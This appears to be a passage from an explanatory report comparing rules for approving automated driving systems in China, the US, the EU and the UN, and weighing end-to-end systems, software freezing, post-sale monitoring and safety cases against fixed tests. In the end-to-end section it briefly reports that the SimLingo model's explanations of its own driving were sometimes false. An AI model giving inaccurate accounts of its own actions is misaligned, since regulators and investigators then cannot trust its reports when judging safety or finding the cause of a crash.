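China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It requires an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes three layers of checks: a review of the company's safety capabilities, an audit of its safety dossier, and third-party tests in simulation, on a proving ground and on roads. SESEC considers the standard more detailed than GTR 26, with test scenarios suited to Chinese traffic. These scenarios should help find failures in Chinese conditions, but they also make a pass in China limited evidence of safety in Europe.

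The United States voted for GTR 26 but does not require federal approval of automated driving systems before sale. In July 2026, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, advanced test methods and improvements after deployment. Comments are open until 31 July 2027, so final guidance is some way off. For now, federal regulators deal with bad updates mainly through investigations and recalls, as in the Waymo cases. Companies can release updates without waiting for approval, which speeds up fixes but also lets faulty updates reach vehicles.

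| Rules | Who decides before sale | Main evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | An authority in one participating country | Safety management, safety case, three kinds of test | Expected to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU 2022/1426 | A national type-approval authority | Safety argument plus minimum performance in listed scenarios | In force; small series only, except for parking |
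| China's GB 44721-2026 | The industry ministry | Company review, safety dossier, third-party tests | Mandatory for new types from July 2027 |
| United States | The manufacturer | Its own, with voluntary guidance | NHTSA is revising the guidance |

### Do end-to-end systems need their own rules?

End-to-end systems give inspectors fewer intermediate results to examine. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN drafting group first identify the issues with such systems, then discuss possible requirements and then consider amendments. Japan acknowledged benefits in its paper, including flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps. It also raised concerns that it is hard to see how the system reaches a decision, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash.

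Japan then collected the views of governments and industry. GlobalAutoRegs reports broad agreement that Regulation 185 generally applies to end-to-end systems and that these systems should not be treated as a special case. Participants also recognised that explaining failures is important. Japan wants to move to the second step, which could lead to amendments or only to revised guidance. The subject is on the agenda for a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. China is preparing separate guidance on testing end-to-end systems. The draft is out for comment and would not be mandatory.

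The case against a special category seems strong. Many systems, including Waymo's, fall between modular and end-to-end, and a rule for one design would invite arguments about which products it covers. Modular systems can also fail for obscure reasons. A requirement to find the cause of a failure would apply to every design and be harder to meet for opaque ones. But regulators should be careful about what they accept as an explanation, since SimLingo's descriptions of its own driving were sometimes false.

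### What freezing solves

Freezing the software ensures that the version on the road is the version that was tested. After a crash, investigators can rerun the same version. Miles driven by different cars count as evidence about the same system, and if the software has a fault, one update can correct it in every car.

But frozen software can be wrong from the start about conditions that the test left out, as the learned models in *Fail2Drive* often were. It also cannot learn from its failures on its own. The AI working group's June draft lists distribution shift and thin test coverage among the risks of AI, along with concept drift, where the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes over time.

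Other parts of the system also keep changing. In 2023, the ITU expert warned that new map data could make both driver assistance and automated driving perform worse. Sensors age, and remote assistance may become slower as a fleet grows, as it did in San Francisco. A regulator that checks only whether the driving network has changed would miss all these changes.

A complete freeze would also have a drawback, since the controllers with fixed grip values did worse than the adaptive one in the simulations by Zhou and colleagues. It makes more sense to allow narrow adaptation within limits and test the car with different learned values than to ban every parameter that changes on the road.

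Monitoring after sale can catch some of what the initial tests missed. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on warning signs that precede crashes, based on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Such measures could reveal a bad update before anyone is hurt. They would not have caught most of the school bus violations, because a car can pass a stopped bus without coming close to anything.

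### Safety cases or fixed tests?

The best argument for a safety case is that no practical set of tests can establish the safety level regulators want. The EU regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the calculation used earlier, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 vehicles driving day and night. So a manufacturer has to combine test results with evidence about its design, its simulators and its ability to respond to problems. A safety case can combine this evidence for either a parking system or a robotaxi, and the manufacturer can revise it when the software or the ODD changes.

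Its weakness is that the manufacturer chooses the argument and collects most of the evidence. Under the EU rules, the authority assesses the safety concept through spot checks. Two competent authorities might judge the same document differently, and with mutual recognition a manufacturer could apply to the more lenient one. The new UN rules also have gaps. In September 2026, the UK listed requirements in Regulation 185 with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, regards the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not definitive validation of the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

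A fixed test is much harder to dispute, because every manufacturer must meet the same requirement and an authority that refuses approval can point to a measured failure. But like Euro NCAP's tests, it covers a narrow range of situations, and manufacturers may tune their systems to pass it.

Fixed tests alone are too narrow to justify approving learned software, but a failed test can be a good reason to refuse approval. The EU and Chinese rules come closer to using tests this way than a safety case alone does, because they require tests in addition to the manufacturer's argument. An authority could also withhold the exact test values until the test and require a few basic tests to be repeated after every update.
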